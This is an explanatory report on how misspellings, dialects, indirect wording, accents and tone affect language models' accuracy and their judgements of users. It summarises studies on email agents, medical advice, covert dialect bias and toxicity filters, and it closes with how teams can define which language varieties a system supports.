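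Different tokenisers split the same word differently. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 tokenisers from well-known models. Most split the old spelling "capitall" into "capit" and "all", but two split it into "capital" and "l", which keeps the familiar word whole. Occasionally an error improves the split. The Turkish word *saatteki* ("in the hour") has the root *saat* ("hour"). Two tokenisers break up the root in the correct spelling, giving "sa", "atte" and "ki", but keep it whole in the misspelling *saatdeki*, giving "saat", "de" and "ki".

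The list of tokens depends on frequency, so a very common error such as "teh" may have its own token. National spellings such as British *colour* are usually frequent enough in web text to have one too.

A bad split does not always lead to a wrong answer, because the model also uses the surrounding words. In "the youneg man helped his grandmother", few words other than *young* would fit. According to *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), researchers think the early layers of a language model, the first stages of its calculation, combine pieces of words back into whole ones. Models can do this even with rare splits. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct still performs well when Chinese text is split character by character.

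A misspelling can cause wrong answers even when it produces a familiar token. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of their 14 models gave the wrong answer, although both words have their own tokens. The models were small, and larger ones may well get this example right. But autocorrect can produce the same kind of error, and a spell-checker that checks each word separately will not catch it.

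### Typing errors

Zhao and colleagues used their typing-error generator to test 18 open models: three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, with and without instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions). The five tasks, which together covered 12 languages, were judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, answering exam questions, solving school maths problems and translating. The researchers added errors only to the test material, not to the instructions.

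With one error for every ten words, the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model (1 billion parameters) lost 9.9% of its original average score. The 4-billion model lost 5.7% and the 12-billion model lost 3.7%. Larger OLMo models also lost less than smaller ones, but the Qwen models showed no such trend, losing 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest.

Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but did not seem to make models more robust to errors. On the maths problems, the tuned Gemma models' average score fell from about 48 to 33 when the text had four errors per ten words. Adding more worked examples to the prompt did not reduce the losses either.

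The effect of errors depended heavily on the task. At the 10% rate, the Qwen models' scores hardly changed on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from just over 50 to about 45 on questions about a passage. At higher rates, maths scores fell most. One likely reason is that the general sense of a sentence is often enough to judge what follows from it, while a maths problem may depend on every word. Accuracy also generally fell as errors increased on harder competition problems from 2025 and 2026.

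Losses also varied by language, and the pattern differed between model families. At the 10% rate, the Gemma models lost 11.9% in Russian, 10.6% in Bengali and 1.5% in German. The Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali but only 4.7% in Russian. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models are more robust in languages with plenty of training data and a Latin script. The Gemma models' English score rose by 2%, so differences of a percent or two probably mean little.

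An error rate of 10% is high but not absurd, since *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) cites estimates that up to 7% of the words in clinical notes are misspelled. Zhao and colleagues also checked their generator against real misspellings from Wikipedia, using one mid-sized Gemma model. At the 10% rate, scores with real and generated errors were within four points on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, the exam questions, the model scored 37.8 with real errors and 43.4 with generated ones. Some of the Wikipedia edits replaced a word with one of a different meaning, which may explain part of that difference. The study covers only physical keyboards, so it leaves out autocorrect and phone typing errors.

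Short commands give a model less context for working out a misspelled word. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on 500 voice-assistant requests averaging about seven words. For each request, the model had to choose one of 60 intents, such as setting an alarm. The researchers then added typing errors, removed capitals, removed punctuation or swapped neighbouring words. They focused on the 28 models with at least moderate accuracy on the original requests.

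Typing errors lowered accuracy the most, by between 1.3 and 25.9 percentage points. Swapping words lowered it by 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Removing capitals changed accuracy by 0.0 points for all 28 models, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case. If so, the test did not measure the effect of removing capitals.

Accuracy on clean requests did not predict how well models handled typing errors. The last column below shows each model's accuracy on clean requests minus the accuracy it lost to typing errors.

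| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from typing errors | Accuracy with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 points | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 points | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 points | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 points | 25.9% |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean requests, but its lead over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disappeared when the requests contained errors. The exact order is uncertain because Ganesh and colleagues used only one random set of errors, and the margin of error with 500 requests is about four points either way. The DeepSeek model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the test allowed only 20 tokens of output, so some of its loss in accuracy may come from running out of space. A team choosing between models should add several sets of errors to its own users' requests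 and compare the results.

### Scripts, abbreviations and slang

Many people write Farsi or Chinese in Latin letters, often because they have a Latin keyboard. Altıntaş and colleagues measured how this and other common habits affect a model's accuracy. They trained 14 models, each with about 1 billion parameters, on text in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The models differed only in their tokenisers. Native speakers translated 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of Japan is", and rewrote them in ways that real users might. The table shows the average fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

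| Change to the question | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chinese in Latin letters | 60% |
| Farsi in Latin letters | 55% |
| English shortened to a web search | 38% |
| English with abbreviations | 26% |
| Colloquial English | 16% |
| Turkish typed on an English keyboard | 16% |
| Italian with abbreviations | 11% |
| Traditional instead of simplified Chinese characters | 11% |

The models answered 92% of the original Chinese questions correctly, so a 60% fall leaves them at about 37%, compared with 25% for guessing between four options. Romanised Chinese is rare in training text, which probably explains much of the loss. Traditional characters, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, reduced accuracy far less. A product for Chinese speakers may therefore work well with simplified and traditional characters but fail for someone typing in Latin letters.

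The sizes of these falls need some caution because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most of their models already answered correctly, which left much more room for scores to fall than to rise. The ranking of the changes is more informative than the individual figures. A weak model can also look robust on this measure. The model using the TokenMonster tokeniser had the smallest average fall, but also the lowest accuracy on the original questions.

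Making the models larger helped only a little. With the same tokeniser, the average fall was 26% for models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, and 22% for one with 7 billion. Most of the improvement was on noise, a category that includes typing errors, scanning errors and stray spaces. That agrees with the Gemma results. Scale seems to help with typing errors more than with abbreviations or an unfamiliar script, at least up to this size. Commercial-scale models, which were larger and had trained for far longer, were also only modestly more robust.

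Everyday words for symptoms may be easier for a model than technical abbreviations. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) reports that clinicians have seen ChatGPT turn "feels like pins and needles in my arms" into the medical term paraesthesia and suggest causes. The paper attributes this to training text that includes health forums and articles in everyday language, where a model can learn which medical terms match patients' phrases. By the same reasoning, a model has no examples of slang newer than its training text, or of an abbreviation only one hospital uses, so it has to rely on the rest of the message or on a definition the developer supplies.

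The ChatGPT observations are examples rather than error rates. A clinic would still need to test the abbreviations its own staff use, including those that mean different things in different departments.

### The same request in other words

People also phrase the same request in different ways. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects email assistants. They rewrote each request in ten styles: direct or indirect, formal or casual, concise or verbose, calm or emotionally charged, and grammatical or ungrammatical. For example, an indirect version of "Delete the email from Ana" might be "I don't think I need that email from Ana any more."

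A language model, gpt-5.4-mini, wrote the style variants. For the styles most likely to cause trouble, it wrote six candidates at a time, each framed differently, so that the test would not depend on one stock phrase. Multi-VALUE, the rule-based tool described earlier, produced versions in Indian, Singaporean, Black South African and Nigerian English. The researchers kept these rules from changing names, addresses and times.

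Each variant then had to pass several checks:

1. A program confirmed that the numbers and protected details were unchanged.
2. A second language model, gpt-5.4, judged whether the variant still asked for exactly the same thing.
3. The variant had to show the intended style or, for a dialect, at least two documented features of that dialect.
4. For four of the styles, the judge also had to find the text plausible as something a person would type.

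Two of the researchers independently labelled 120 variants. They agreed on whether the meaning had stayed the same for all 120, and on style and plausibility for about 80%.

The tests used three benchmarks. EnronQA has 400 questions about someone's email archive. The system searches for five relevant emails and answers from them. ToolTalk has 50 conversations in which an agent, a model that can operate software, must make the right calls to tools such as a calendar. WorkBench has 90 email tasks, and the agent passes each one only if the mailbox and other records end up exactly as they should.

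The table gives the results for gpt-5.6-terra, a 2026 model from OpenAI. The first row is its score on the original requests, and the other rows show the change from that score in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Version of the request | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
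| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotionally charged | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

Indirect phrasing was the only style that reduced performance on all three benchmarks. It also lowered the scores of the two other models, gpt-5.4-mini and Kimi-K2.6, on both benchmarks they were tested on. Five of the six results across the three models were significant.

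Some of the smaller effects are less certain. The researchers made 42 comparisons for gpt-5.6-terra, including the plain rewrites that served as controls, and 16 were significant. If wording had no effect, chance would produce about two significant results. Even one of the controls, a concise rewrite, lowered the ToolTalk score by 9.0 points. ToolTalk has only 50 conversations, so an effect of several points can also be statistically insignificant, as with Nigerian English.

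Chen and colleagues think the indirect and formal versions failed because the requested action was no longer the main verb. In "I should be grateful if you would delete the email from Ana", "delete" is in a subordinate clause. On WorkBench, only 4.7% of the indirect versions kept the original request's verb as the main verb. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately, for example by moving the verb without making the request more formal.

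The agents' failures were mostly omissions. On ToolTalk, the share of required actions that gpt-5.6-terra carried out fell by about 11 percentage points with indirect requests and 10 with formal ones, while the rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks on which the agent used no tool from 0.4% to 12.2%, while unwanted changes fell from 8.9% to 4.8%. With indirect wording on WorkBench, the agent nearly always did something, but its actions matched the required ones less well.

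Some omissions may not be mistakes. Someone who says "I don't think I need that email any more" may want it deleted, or may only be thinking aloud. An agent that asked before deleting anything would fail the WorkBench task, because the email would still be there. The researchers' check on meaning reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the judge compared each variant with the original, which stated what the user wanted, while a real assistant has only the hint. A test for a product should count asking a sensible question separately from doing nothing.

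The EnronQA results show why it helps to test each part of a system. With BM25, a search method that matches words, verbose requests reduced accuracy by 26.0 points because the extra words pushed the right email out of the top five results. With SPLADE, the learned search method used in the table, verbose requests hardly affected the search and reduced accuracy by only 3.0 points. Changing the search method would help less with indirect and dialect requests. These lowered accuracy more than they lowered the search's success rate, because the system often found the right email but still answered wrongly.

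The rewritten styles also caused errors more often on harder questions. Of the answers that had been correct, 4.3% became wrong when the question needed at least three steps of reasoning, compared with 1.6% for simple questions. A test with only simple questions could miss most of these failures.

### Synthetic dialect at full strength

The dialect results show that gpt-5.6-terra can lose accuracy when only the grammar of a request changes, but they probably overstate the effect on real users. Chen and colleagues set Multi-VALUE to its maximum density, so it applied every dialect feature wherever its rules allowed. They describe this as a deliberate worst case. Few people who speak Indian English would put all of its distinctive features into one email request, and many use fewer in writing than in speech.

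Some of the text may also contain grammar that no speaker would use. Even at ordinary density, about a third of Multi-VALUE's Indian English questions contained errors, and full density creates more chances for error. The 14.7-point loss on ToolTalk could therefore reflect Indian English, faulty imitation of it, or both. Testing with requests written by Indian English speakers would show which.

The model that performed best on clean requests was not the least affected by dialect. Across EnronQA and ToolTalk, gpt-5.6-terra had significant losses in six of eight dialect comparisons, gpt-5.4-mini in four and Kimi-K2.6 in none. This does not prove that Kimi-K2.6 handles dialect better, because the number of significant results depends on how much each model's scores vary as well as how far they fall. But a team cannot assume that choosing the model with the highest overall score will prevent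 these losses.

### Medical advice

Wording can also change what a model recommends to a patient. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took about 200 patient messages, some from a Reddit forum and others written by GPT-4 about cancer patients. They made nine changes that should not affect the medical advice, such as adding typing errors or extra spaces, removing capitals, swapping the patient's gender, or making the tone more uncertain or more colourful (with words like "wow" and "really"). They then recorded whether four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, advised each patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

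Language models can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers first measured how often the advice changed when they ran the original message again. The table shows changes in the advice about managing at home beyond that baseline. The last column covers cases where the advice switched to managing at home although clinicians thought the patient needed more care.

| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice | Extra mistaken switches to home care |
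|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Typing errors | 7.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| No capitals | 6.0 points | 4.6 points |

Typing errors made the advice less stable without clearly shifting it in one direction. Removing capitals caused slightly fewer changes overall, but more of them were mistaken switches to home care. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, because errors in one direction offset errors in the other. A team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the extra patients wrongly advised to stay at home. Some text changes also affected women more than men. Adding extra spaces, for instance, led to about 7% more errors for female patients.

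Gourabathina and colleagues ran a second test on 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, some presented as conversations. Typing errors reduced diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the format. But swapping the patient's gender, removing capitals and adding exclamation marks all reduced it by similar amounts, about 5 to 8 points. It would be surprising if such different changes were all equally harmful, so some step that every changed case went through may have caused part of the loss.

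Two later studies from the same group compare models with people. Neither tested typing errors, so they can confirm only the findings on tone and gender. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students and four models answered the same three questions. The researchers concluded that changes in gender and tone affected the models more than the students.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the study measured mutual information, which is how much someone's decision on the original case reveals about their decision on the changed one. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, even though its advice never changes. The models in this study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or referral, so their scores were bound to be low. The students, by contrast, often disagreed with one another.

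The third study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has better comparisons. It used ten doctors, with an average of 12 years' experience, and five models. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority decision 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did. A colourful tone reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, but no change reduced it by more than 3.6 points.

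A colourful rewrite might accidentally make a symptom sound worse, in which case the advice should change. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority decision had stayed the same. Averaged over all four changes in tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. The doctors' accuracy barely changed, but this result is less useful than the models' losses because it is partly due to selecting cases where the doctors' decision had stayed the same.

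The 2026 study supports the earlier finding that tone can change medical advice, but not the direction of the change. In the first study, the changes in tone led models to recommend too little care more often. In the 2026 study, most models recommended too much care, and the changes often made this worse. The models, cases and questions differed, so either result could hold for a particular product. All three studies used models to write the changes in tone, and GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models are now well behind the best available. A clinic should test its system on messages from its own patients and count unnecessary and missed appointments separately, since an average could hide either.

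## Systems that understand the words but judge the speaker

Suppose two people apply to rent a flat. One writes "I always pay my rent on time", and the other writes "I be paying my rent on time", which means much the same in African American English (AAE). A language model that screens applications may understand both sentences and still rate the second applicant as less reliable. An accuracy test would miss this because the model understood both sentences.

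*The Dialect Tax* (2026) reports that language models recognise matched standard and dialect texts as having the same meaning but perform worse on dialect. The gap grows over several stages, from splitting the text into tokens to generating the answer.

### The matched-guise design

Sociolinguists have used the matched-guise technique since the 1960s to study attitudes to speech. Participants rate recordings of one speaker saying the same thing in different accents, so differences in the ratings reflect their attitudes to the accents. According to *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026), human listeners rate speakers with non-standard accents as less competent and less employable, and some callers with such accents have been told a property was unavailable when other callers got an appointment.

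Researchers test models in the same way, by presenting the same content in two varieties of a language and comparing the model's judgements of the speaker. This is a type of invariance test.

Many studies of written dialect use the model's word probabilities. The model receives a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be", along with the text, and the researchers record how probable each adjective is as the next word. For *n* matched pairs of texts, the association between an adjective *a* and the dialect is

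score(*a*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log( P(*a* | dialect text) / P(*a* | standard text) )

If the model assigns "reliable" a probability of 0.4% after the standard text and 0.3% after the dialect text, that pair contributes log(0.75), or about −0.29, to the average. A negative average means the model associates the adjective less with the dialect than with the standard text.

The design works only if nothing else differs between the two versions. Spoken versions can use identical words, but written versions have to differ in wording, so they may also differ in formality or in how common their spellings are. A useful control is an informal or misspelled text in the standard variety. If it lowers the ratings as much as the dialect version does, the model may be reacting to informality rather than to the dialect.

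### Judgements of people who write in dialect

The best-known results come from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). Language models associated AAE speakers with stereotypes more negative than any recorded in experiments with people. When the prompt mentioned African Americans openly, the models' associations were much more positive. When asked to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke, the models were more likely to give AAE speakers less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

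Larger models were better at processing African American English and showed less open prejudice, but they showed more covert prejudice. A team therefore cannot assume that a model will judge a dialect's speakers more fairly because it understands the dialect better. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* lists the models as GPT-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, RoBERTa and T5, all several generations old, so the trend may not hold for newer models.

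A more recent study, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, won a best paper award at the AIES conference in October 2026. For the study, Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji gave ten open-weight models 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in Standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how strongly each model associated the writer with adjectives such as "trustworthy" and "shady" (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). They tested the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate to see whether the bias changed as the relationship became closer. Across more than half a million scored observations, they found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

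Earlier work compared AAE with standard American English, which cannot show whether a model is reacting to the writer's race or to the dialect's low prestige. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin help separate these explanations because they come from the same country but differ in prestige. If a model treats them differently, the difference is hard to attribute to race alone.

The problem also occurs in German. Burke (2025), in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, describes a test of ten models on standard German and seven dialects, including Bavarian and Kölsch. The models had to describe the writers and then assign people to roles, such as choosing whom to hire for work that needs little education. In nearly all the tests, the models attached stereotypes to the dialect speakers.

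### From word probabilities to real decisions

In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah says that covert dialect bias is in the probabilities a model assigns to words and not in the text it produces, so ordinary tests of outputs will not catch it. That is a good reason to look at the probabilities, but it leaves open whether the bias affects anyone.

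Suppose a model has to answer "approve" or "reject", and writing in dialect multiplies the odds of "approve" by 0.8. This lowers a 50% probability of approval to 44%, but a 99% probability only to 98.8%. If the model always gives the more probable answer, the only applicants rejected because of their dialect are those whose probability would otherwise have been between 50% and about 56%.

A bias that is nearly harmless in one product can be serious in a program that ranks applicants. If 200 people want one flat and the program sorts them by the same probability, even the drop from 99% to 98.8% could mean that someone misses the viewing.

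Hofmann and colleagues' models had only the person's way of speaking to go on, whereas real applications also contain other evidence, such as the income and reference a landlord normally sees. The adjective scores cannot show whether strong evidence would outweigh the dialect or whether a model would interpret the same evidence less generously because of the dialect.

Other findings about probabilities are less directly tied to decisions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The models consistently assigned higher probability to continuations in standard English, even when the text so far was in AAE. That is a fault in a writing assistant that should preserve the user's dialect, but it is not a negative judgment of the user.

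Studies of actual ratings are closer to what a product does, though some are very small. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba asked GPT-4 to score news texts for professionalism from 1 to 10. The model gave the Nigerian English versions lower scores and described some of their features as errors. The study used only four texts and an old model.

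A letting agency could test its own system more directly. It would take a few hundred past applications, have speakers of each variety rewrite the free text without changing the facts, and run every version through the whole product. It would then count how many decisions or rankings changed and in which direction. It would also need to rerun the originals to see how many results change even when the text stays the same.

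### Accents in speech language models

A speech language model receives the accent along with the words, so the accent could affect how it judges a speaker, or how useful its replies are, even when the grammar is standard. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, used voice cloning to ask three models the same 40 questions in six English accents, with and without hesitations. Two of the models, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed all six accents about equally well, with error rates between 5.8% and 9.1%. The researchers then used several methods to compare the 2,880 replies:

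- Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Accent made no significant difference overall.
- The same model compared pairs of replies. Those to Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192, with the rest tied. The difference is significant by itself (p = 0.007), but only just so after allowing for the choice of the worst of six accents.
- Eighteen people picked the most and least helpful of four replies without knowing the accents. They ranked replies to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly below replies to US voices. Replies to Indian voices came top.

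The weaker replies were polite but vague. OmniVinci produced 568 of the 879 replies rated 1 or 2 for helpfulness, and Qwen3-Omni produced four, so the choice of model mattered far more than the accent. Each accent had only one male and one female voice, so the differences between accents could come from those particular voices.

The models' replies differed by accent even when they could not name the accent. When the researchers asked them to identify it, the models answered mainstream US English 95% of the time, and their accuracy was barely above chance. Asking a model to identify accents is therefore a poor way to check it for bias.

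The effect depends heavily on the task. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models recordings of 406 people, with six first languages between them, reading the same English paragraph. The models then had to suggest hobbies, write a story about the speaker, or act as a shop assistant, casting director or hiring manager. The study scored how much the distribution of answers differed between accents, from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

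| Task | Average score | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 12.3 | 6 of 12 |
| Profiling a shopper | 11.7 | 3 of 12 |
| Writing a story | 9.9 | 6 of 12 |
| Casting an actor | 8.3 | 3 of 12 |
| Reviewing a job candidate | 2.3 | 1 of 12 |

Chance alone produces a score above zero with this many speakers, so the right-hand column is the better guide. Not every difference is unfair. Suggesting football to some speakers and chess to others does less harm than suggesting different salaries.

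The low score for job candidates is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks. The speakers read a set paragraph instead of answering interview questions, so the models had little to review. Four models scored exactly zero, as any model would if it gave everyone the same review. In a second test, 24 speakers read 400 sentences each. The average score for candidate reviews was again low, at 2.0, but the differences were significant for seven of the 12 models.

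Tests with a correct answer give more reassuring results. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) put spoken multiple-choice questions to nine models in English, Chinese and Korean, with two or three accents in each language. The models were relatively robust to accent and gender. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered between 80% and 82% of the English questions correctly in American, British and Indian accents. Reversing the order of the options had a larger effect, lowering its accuracy by up to 6.75 points across the three languages. All the voices were synthetic. More importantly, a model can answer a chemistry question without judging the person asking it, so this kind of test can miss bias against the speaker.

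A model that passes a bias test with fixed answers can still treat accents differently when it answers freely. *VoiceBBQ* (2025), which used fixed answers, found that accent made almost no difference to the social bias in Qwen2-Audio's answers, while LLaMA-Omni was sensitive to the speaker's voice. The paper attributes this difference to the models' designs. But when Lin and colleagues had 12 models profile shoppers in free-form answers, Qwen2-Audio had the highest accent score.

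*"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, a post on the blog Language Log, describes tests in which some current voice products acted on a caller's words and ignored the delivery. In one test, a crying caller to the emergency services insisted that everything was fine, and GPT Realtime 2 ended the call. The systems only partly perceived accents, which might limit how much they judge people by accent. However, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues found that replies can differ between accents even when a model cannot identify the accent.

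These studies show that accent can affect how some models treat a speaker, and that the effect varies so much between models and tasks that one study's figure can't be applied to another product. A company that uses a speech model to assess people should test the model on that task with recordings of many real speakers.

### Toxicity filters

Software that removes abusive messages can penalise a dialect without judging the person who wrote them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that people labelling several widely used collections of tweets had marked those with features of AAE as toxic more often than others. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in AAE. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect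 it was in. Much of the problem therefore lay in the labels, and more data labelled the same way would not have fixed it.

Those classifiers are old, but the test still applies to any filter. A platform should collect harmless messages in each variety, have speakers of that variety decide what counts as harmless, and measure the share that the filter flags. If the filter flags 2% of harmless messages in standard English and 4% in AAE, AAE speakers lose legitimate posts at twice the rate.

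### Separating transcription from judgement

One response is to transcribe the speech with a recogniser and give only the transcript to the language model that makes the judgement. This removes accent, pitch and any other direct cue in the sound. In a video interview it also removes the face. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged a speaker's proficiency differently when the same audio came with a different face.

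The transcript still contains the speaker's grammar and vocabulary, so the problems with written dialect remain. It also contains habits of phrasing, such as hedging. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) found that language models marked down answers with hedges such as "I think" in simulated job interviews, even though the content was equivalent. Penalizing hedges as a sign of doubt may be reasonable when an employer is assessing how sure the candidate is, but not when the employer is assessing whether the candidate knows the answer.

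Separating a speaker's words from their voice hides the accent, but the accent can still affect how the speaker is judged, through errors in the transcript. Speech recognisers make more errors on some accents, and these errors look like the speaker's own. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in automatic subtitles lowered ratings of both the speaker and the content. A language model may also give lower ratings when a transcript contains errors, so a system that hides the accent still needs equally good transcripts for every accent.

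Rewriting the transcript in standard English would remove most of the remaining dialect, but it could also change the meaning, for example by dropping habitual *be*. It is safer for a letting agency to extract only the facts it needs, such as income and rent history, and base its decision on those. The agency can then check the extracted facts against documents for each group of applicants. This does not work when the system has to assess speech itself, as in a spoken English exam. Examiners then have to decide which features of an accent should affect the mark, and test whether the others do.

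## Choosing which varieties and conditions to support

A team that has measured its system's errors for each group still has to decide which groups and conditions the system should serve. Many teams never make this decision openly. They list "English" or "Arabic" as supported, and some people find out only when they try the product that it cannot process their variety of the language.

### Recording the facts and choosing an outcome

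For each variety or condition, the team should write down:

1. its share of the people who need the service, including those who have stopped using it
2. the current error, measured by whether people get what they asked for as well as by word error rate (WER)
3. the harm that an error causes
4. the cost of improvement, including new tests after every update
5. whether these users have another route that works about as well

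The team then has four options. It can support the group if the system meets a pass mark the team set before testing. It can support the group with a safeguard, such as reading a date back to the caller, if this catches enough of the errors. It can route the group elsewhere, such as to a receptionist or an interpreter. Or it can declare the variety or condition unsupported and tell people before they start that the system will not work reliably for them, without arranging an alternative.

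The table uses invented figures to show how a doctor's surgery might do this for an automated booking line. An error is a call that ends with the wrong appointment or none, and the highest acceptable error rate is 5%.

| Calls | Share | Errors | Harm of an error | Cost to improve | Other route | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, local accent, quiet room | 68% | 3% | Delay | Low | Receptionist | Support |
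| English, other accents, quiet room | 12% | 8% | Delay | Moderate | Receptionist | Support with a safeguard |
| Polish | 12% | Untested | Missed care | High | Interpreter | Route elsewhere |
| Speech affected by illness | 2% | 40% | Missed care | High | Receptionist | Route elsewhere |
| English, several people talking nearby | 6% | 35% | Short delay | High | Ring from a quieter place | Unsupported |

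The surgery's booking line misses the pass mark for callers with other accents. Its error rate for them would fall from 8% to 2% if it read every booking back, callers noticed three-quarters of the errors, and a receptionist took over those calls. The surgery would have to measure how many errors callers notice, because someone who finds the machine hard to talk to may confirm a wrong booking just to end the call.

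A group's share of calls should affect what the team spends money on first, but not the pass mark. Out of 1,000 calls, callers whose speech is affected by illness account for eight errors and local callers for about 20. A team that ranked groups by total errors would deal with local callers first, although 3% of their calls fail, compared with 40% for the smaller group.

Declaring a condition unsupported is easier to justify when people can change it. A caller can usually leave a noisy room but cannot be expected to change accent. However, some people cannot change a condition that most others can. The Next Web reports that a South Yorkshire patient needed a speakerphone because a stroke had left her able to hold the handset with only one hand.

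None of the four outcomes is acceptable when errors are frequent and harmful, no safeguard catches them, and users have no other route to the service. The organisation then has to create another route or keep its old service. Most of the decisions in the surgery's table depend on having a receptionist, so the surgery would have to make them again if the automated line replaced the receptionist.

The team also needs enough test calls to know whether a group passes. Three errors in 100 calls from 100 different people give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 8.5%, so even the local callers' error rate might be above 5%. With 18 errors in 600 calls, the interval narrows to roughly 1.8% to 4.7%.

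### The supported range as a specification

Together, these decisions define the system's supported range, which safety engineers call its operational design domain. The term comes from the car industry, where it means the conditions under which an automated vehicle should work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a similar definition for any AI system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026).

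Such a specification has two parts. The taxonomy lists the parameters, such as an aircraft's altitude, and the permitted range of each. The ontology describes how the parameters affect one another. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed.

A language system's taxonomy could list:

- the varieties it accepts as input and those it produces as output
- the ages and speech conditions of the people who tested it
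- the devices and phone lines, and the lowest signal-to-noise ratio for each kind of noise
- the tasks, and any specialist vocabulary they need

Its ontology would record which combinations cause problems. For example, in tests by Ginjala and colleagues, the same noise raised a recogniser's WER for Indian speakers but not for Canadian speakers. A specification with separate limits for accent and noise would miss this interaction, because if it permitted Indian accents and noise at 10 dB, it would also permit the two together.

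These boundaries are hard to specify even for vehicles. Christensen and colleagues note that the ranges of some parameters are fairly obvious, but the connections between parameters can be almost impossible to define beforehand, for instance when they depend on the weather. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five varieties, four noise levels, three kinds of device and three tasks make 180 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one combination is below 5%, a team needs 59 independent test calls without a failure, which comes to 10,620 calls for all 180 combinations.

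Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses the example of automated trains to suggest dividing conditions into smaller classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. By this rule, "Scottish English" would be too broad a class if the system did well on Edinburgh speakers and badly on Glaswegians. Wiesbrock accepts that hardly anyone has the resources to do this systematically, but argues that a rough model of the conditions is better than none.

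The specification should also give how often each class occurs, because overall accuracy depends on the mix of users. In an example from Wiesbrock, two testers measure the same program's accuracy as 94% and 86% because they choose different mixes of cat and dog pictures. A supplier's overall accuracy for "English" therefore means little unless the buyer knows who took part in the test.

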